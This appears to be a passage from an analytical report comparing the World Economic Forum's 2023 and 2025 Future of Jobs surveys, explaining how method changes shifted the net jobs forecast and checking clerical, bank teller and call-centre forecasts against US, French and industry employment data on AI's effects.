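The net figure has changed sign three times in five editions. The rows do not form a consistent series because the Forum changed its countries, occupations and calculations between editions. The 2025 edition was still the newest listed in the World Economic Forum's *Our insights and tools* in August 2026. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy*, published after the 2025 edition, describes possible outcomes for 2030 and does not replace the survey. In January 2026 the World Economic Forum (2026) described businesses as "still divided on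 the impact and direction of AI".

The Forum changed enough between 2023 and 2025 that the two net figures need careful comparison:

| | 2023 edition | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Companies surveyed | 803 | 1,043 |
| Minimum size | 100 employees | 500 employees |
| Survey dates | November 2022 to February 2023 | May to September 2024 |
| Workers to whom the Forum applied the forecasts | 673 million | 1.18 billion |
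| Workers in the ILO data | 820 million | 2.76 billion, with an estimate for China |
| Jobs created, as a share of current jobs | 10.2% | 14% |
| Jobs eliminated, as a share of current jobs | 12.3% | 8% |

Covering more workers can turn a forecast loss into a gain only if the added workers are in occupations that employers expect to grow. If the Forum had simply applied the 2023 result of about −2 percent to 1.18 billion workers, it would have forecast a loss of about 25 million jobs. But it also added many farmworkers, whose numbers employers expected to grow. The 2025 edition counted more than 200 million of them, and they account for 35 million of its forecast net gain of 78 million jobs. The 2023 edition forecast only 3 million additional jobs in agriculture because it covered only about 10 million people there, mainly machine operators. Its expected growth rate was higher, at 30 percent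 compared with at most 17.5 percent in the 2025 edition.

If farm work is left out of both editions, the forecast net change in jobs goes from about −2.6 percent in 2023 to about +4.4 percent in 2025, a swing of 7 points. With farm work included, the swing is 8.7 points, so farming accounts for about a fifth of the change.

Part of the net gain comes from an assumption about China. The ILO had no figures for Chinese employment by occupation, so the World Economic Forum assumed that China's labour market had the same structure as the rest of the world's and scaled up its numbers by about 27 percent. Without this step there would still be a net gain of about 62 million jobs.

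The Forum may also have counted a different kind of worker in 2025. It said it used data on employees, as it had in 2023. But the 2023 report cited an ILO estimate of 1.74 billion employees worldwide, while the ILO data in the 2025 report covered 2.18 billion people even before the adjustment for China. The number of employees cannot have grown that much in two years. The 2025 data probably include many self-employed people, such as small farmers, about whom executives of large companies know little.

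The survey questions also changed. In 2023, executives gave the share of their workforce that each group of occupations made up at the time and the share they expected it to make up in 2027. For the 2025 edition, they gave the current share and then estimated how much the group would grow or shrink. If a growing company hires a few more clerks but clerks become a smaller share of its workforce, it can therefore report growth in clerks, whereas the 2023 formula would have shown a fall.

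The newer questionnaire also let companies name up to ten growing occupations, five large and five small but strategically important, and up to five shrinking ones. In 2023 they could name six of each. Both changes probably raised the 2025 total, though the Forum did not publish the results the old questions would have given. Nobody outside the Forum can say how much of the remaining swing reflects greater optimism among employers.

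The 2025 edition also lowered the share of core skills expected to change within five years, from 44 to 39 percent. If the Forum did swap two numbers for 2020, this was the first fall since the series began. Generative AI was spreading through offices at the time, so employers as a group did not respond to it by predicting faster change in skills. The higher minimum company size may also have affected this result.

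### Where employers changed their minds

Some expectations changed in ways that the new method cannot easily explain. In 2023 employers expected moderate growth for graphic designers, but in the 2025 edition graphic designers and legal secretaries were just outside the ten fastest-declining occupations. The World Economic Forum suggested that this might reflect generative AI's growing ability to do knowledge work, and employers named AI and wider digital access as the causes. The Forum had also expected a net loss of 0.6 million jobs, or 4 percent, for car, van and motorcycle drivers, but in 2025 it listed them among the large, growing occupations.

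Clerical work was still forecast to decline. Cashiers, administrative assistants and executive secretaries were again among the occupations expected to decline fastest, and information security analysts and AI specialists among those expected to grow fastest.

For the 2025 edition the Forum also asked employers which trends were behind the changes they expected, and it expressed the answers in jobs. This improves on the 2023 survey, which counted only how many companies thought a trend would create or displace jobs:

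| Trend | Jobs created by 2030 | Jobs displaced by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Wider digital access | 19 million | 9 million |
| AI and information processing | 11 million | 9 million |
| Rising cost of living | 4 million | 3 million |
| Slower economic growth | 2 million | 3 million |

In 2023 the Forum wrote that employers saw the economy as a bigger threat to jobs than technology. In the later survey, employers attributed three times as many job losses to AI and information processing as to slow growth. They also expected robots and autonomous systems to cause a net loss of 5 million jobs. The economic outlook had changed between the two surveys, so the comparison does not prove that the 2023 ranking was wrong at the time.

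The newer survey also provides a check on a forecast from 2020, when companies expected machines to perform 47 percent of tasks by 2025. In 2024 companies said technology mainly performed 22 percent of tasks, people mainly performed 47 percent, and the two together performed 30 percent. If only the tasks performed mainly by technology count as automated, companies had expected more than twice as much automation as they later reported. If the shared tasks count too, the total is 52 percent and the forecast was slightly too low. The Forum divided tasks only between people and machines in 2020, so the result depends on how one classifies shared work, such as drafting a letter with a chatbot.

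### Clerical jobs in US statistics

The 2023 report forecast a fall of around 25 percent in the number of American data entry clerks by 2027. Data USA's *Data entry keyers* gives their number as 375,267 in 2014 and 287,688 in 2024. The site lists this 23.3 percent fall as an annual rate, but it occurred over the whole decade, at about 2.6 percent a year.

At that pace, the number would fall by about 10 percent between 2023 and 2027. To fall by 25 percent in those four years, it would have to drop by about 7 percent a year. The forecast is therefore in the same direction as a long decline that started well before ChatGPT, but employers expected that decline to become almost three times as fast. The ten-year average cannot show whether the decline has begun to speed up.

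The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 339,200 bank teller jobs in 2025 and projected 44,700 fewer by 2035, a fall of 13 percent. Employers in the Forum's survey expected tellers to be among the fastest-declining occupations, over a period less than half as long. The Bureau expects a much slower decline than the employers did, but its figure is also a forecast, so it cannot prove them wrong.

Employment in an occupation can rise for years while machines do part of the work, which is a reason for caution about forecasts that bank teller jobs will decline quickly. In FRED's *Employed full time* (2026), a government data series, the number of full-time tellers rose from 274,000 in 2000 to 342,000 in 2007, although cash machines were already common.

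Totals for the same occupation can also differ widely between sources. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 154,230 data entry keyers in May 2023, little more than half of Data USA's total for the following year. The Bureau surveys employers and leaves out the self-employed, while Data USA uses what people tell the Census Bureau about their own work. Treating the two figures as a trend would make the occupation appear to have nearly doubled in a year.

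Even a single source can be slow to show change. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) combines six employer surveys from a three-year period. Its estimates for May 2025 use answers from as early as November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Bureau updates each workplace's total employment, but it still relies partly on older answers to estimate how many employees work in each occupation. If companies sharply cut the number of clerks they employed in 2025, the published number of clerks would fall only gradually.

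The May 2025 estimates came out in May 2026. On the same schedule, figures for May 2027 would appear in the spring of 2028 and would still include survey responses from late 2024. A full test of the clerical forecasts will therefore not be possible until some time after the forecast period ends.

American figures alone cannot show whether a forecast for many countries was right. Brazilian employers expected nearly twice as large a fall in the number of data entry clerks as American employers did. A slow decline in the United States would be evidence against the American forecast but not the Brazilian one.

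### Adoption of AI and its effects on hiring

The 2023 forecast that about 75 percent of companies would adopt AI by 2027 was easy to meet, because a company could do so by using any kind of AI in one department. Surveys of workers measure something closer to everyday use. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) cites surveys in which adoption among US workers approached 50 percent. If nearly half of workers use AI, almost every company with hundreds of employees must have some who do, so the forecast has probably come true for companies of that size, at least in this loose sense. The Forum's survey did not cover small firms, so a national survey that includes them could find a much lower share without contradicting the forecast.

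The study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues mainly examined how employment had changed since ChatGPT's release. They used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. Their sample followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and included 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, using GPT-4's ratings from the study by Eloundou and colleagues that the Forum had relied on in 2023.

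Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of widespread job losses from AI. Employment in their whole sample grew by about 6 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4 percent in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. For every 100 young workers in each set of occupations at the start, there were later 89 in the more exposed set and 110 in the less exposed set. The reported gap is 19 percent because 89 is 19 percent less than 110. It was 15 percent in the data up to July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

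The gap arose mainly because companies hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. It was largest in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was stable or rising where AI mostly helps workers do tasks themselves.

The authors do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for differences in education between occupations, and exposed and less exposed occupations had already diverged somewhat around the pandemic. It is also larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. But it persists when they exclude technology firms and computing jobs, and it kept widening long after interest rates had peaked. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reported that other researchers had found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the United States and the United Kingdom.

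The only one of these results that bears on the 2023 forecasts is that the most exposed occupations still grew overall, which does not fit a general collapse of office work. But that group mixes clerks with many other occupations, so clerical jobs could be shrinking within it. The Forum did not ask about differences between younger and older workers, so its survey would have recorded no change at a company that replaced ten junior accountants with ten experienced ones.

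French data show a similar pattern. *Generative AI*, a study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues published by the Banque de France in October 2026, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more since late 2022 in occupations highly exposed to generative AI. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* put the decline at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reported a 28 percent fall in junior hiring in office jobs.

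Fewer people were leaving their jobs as well. Firms that reported using AI intensively did not differ significantly from other firms in total employment, so Bergeaud and colleagues saw the first effects in who joins and leaves companies. The Forum's measure of churn excludes this ordinary turnover, and its survey could not have predicted the change. The French finding on total employment is more relevant to the forecasts, and so far it does not support the idea that AI is causing large net job losses.

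A separate French estimate of exposure to generative AI, which does not cover job losses, matches the Forum's view of which jobs are vulnerable. Loupia (2026), in *Les femmes occupent 63 % des postes les plus exposés à l'IA*, reported that economists at the business school HEC Paris and the Banque de France found accounting, administrative and secretarial staff to be the most exposed. Women held about 63 percent of the 4.5 million most exposed jobs, compared with 49.5 percent of all employees' jobs.

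Call centres offer clearer evidence of falling employment in one kind of office work. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by the workforce data company Revelio Labs, put worldwide headcount 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. Headcount had fallen year over year in each of the last eight quarters, after 62 quarters without a year-over-year fall. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment grew in step with other office and administrative work until ChatGPT's release, then stalled or shrank while other white-collar employment kept growing.

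The decline began in rich countries, and some of it there could be due to jobs moving abroad. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that AI might make it easier to trade labour across countries by reducing language barriers. The Philippines has gained jobs. *AI remains helpful to contact centers* (Ayeng, 2026) reports that an industry association there counted 1.68 million workers in contact centres and related business services, about 4 percent more than before, though this count covers more than call centres. Offshoring also cannot explain a fall in the worldwide total.

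Call-centre employment fell 5.3 percent in under three years, a much slower decline than the 25 to 35 percent that employers predicted for clerks and secretaries by 2027. Call-centre work is a different occupation, but chatbots can take over much of it, so one would expect generative AI to reduce employment there early.

Revelio Labs also tracked where call-centre workers in middle-income countries went next. Of those who moved, 10.8 percent found work in technical support, customer success (helping clients use a product), or software and data, where median pay was 7 to 13 percent higher. Half went to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. Better-paid office work was growing in the same countries, but few people leaving call centres moved into it, which is relevant to the criticism that the Forum's forecasts don't account for how hard it is for displaced workers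 to change jobs.
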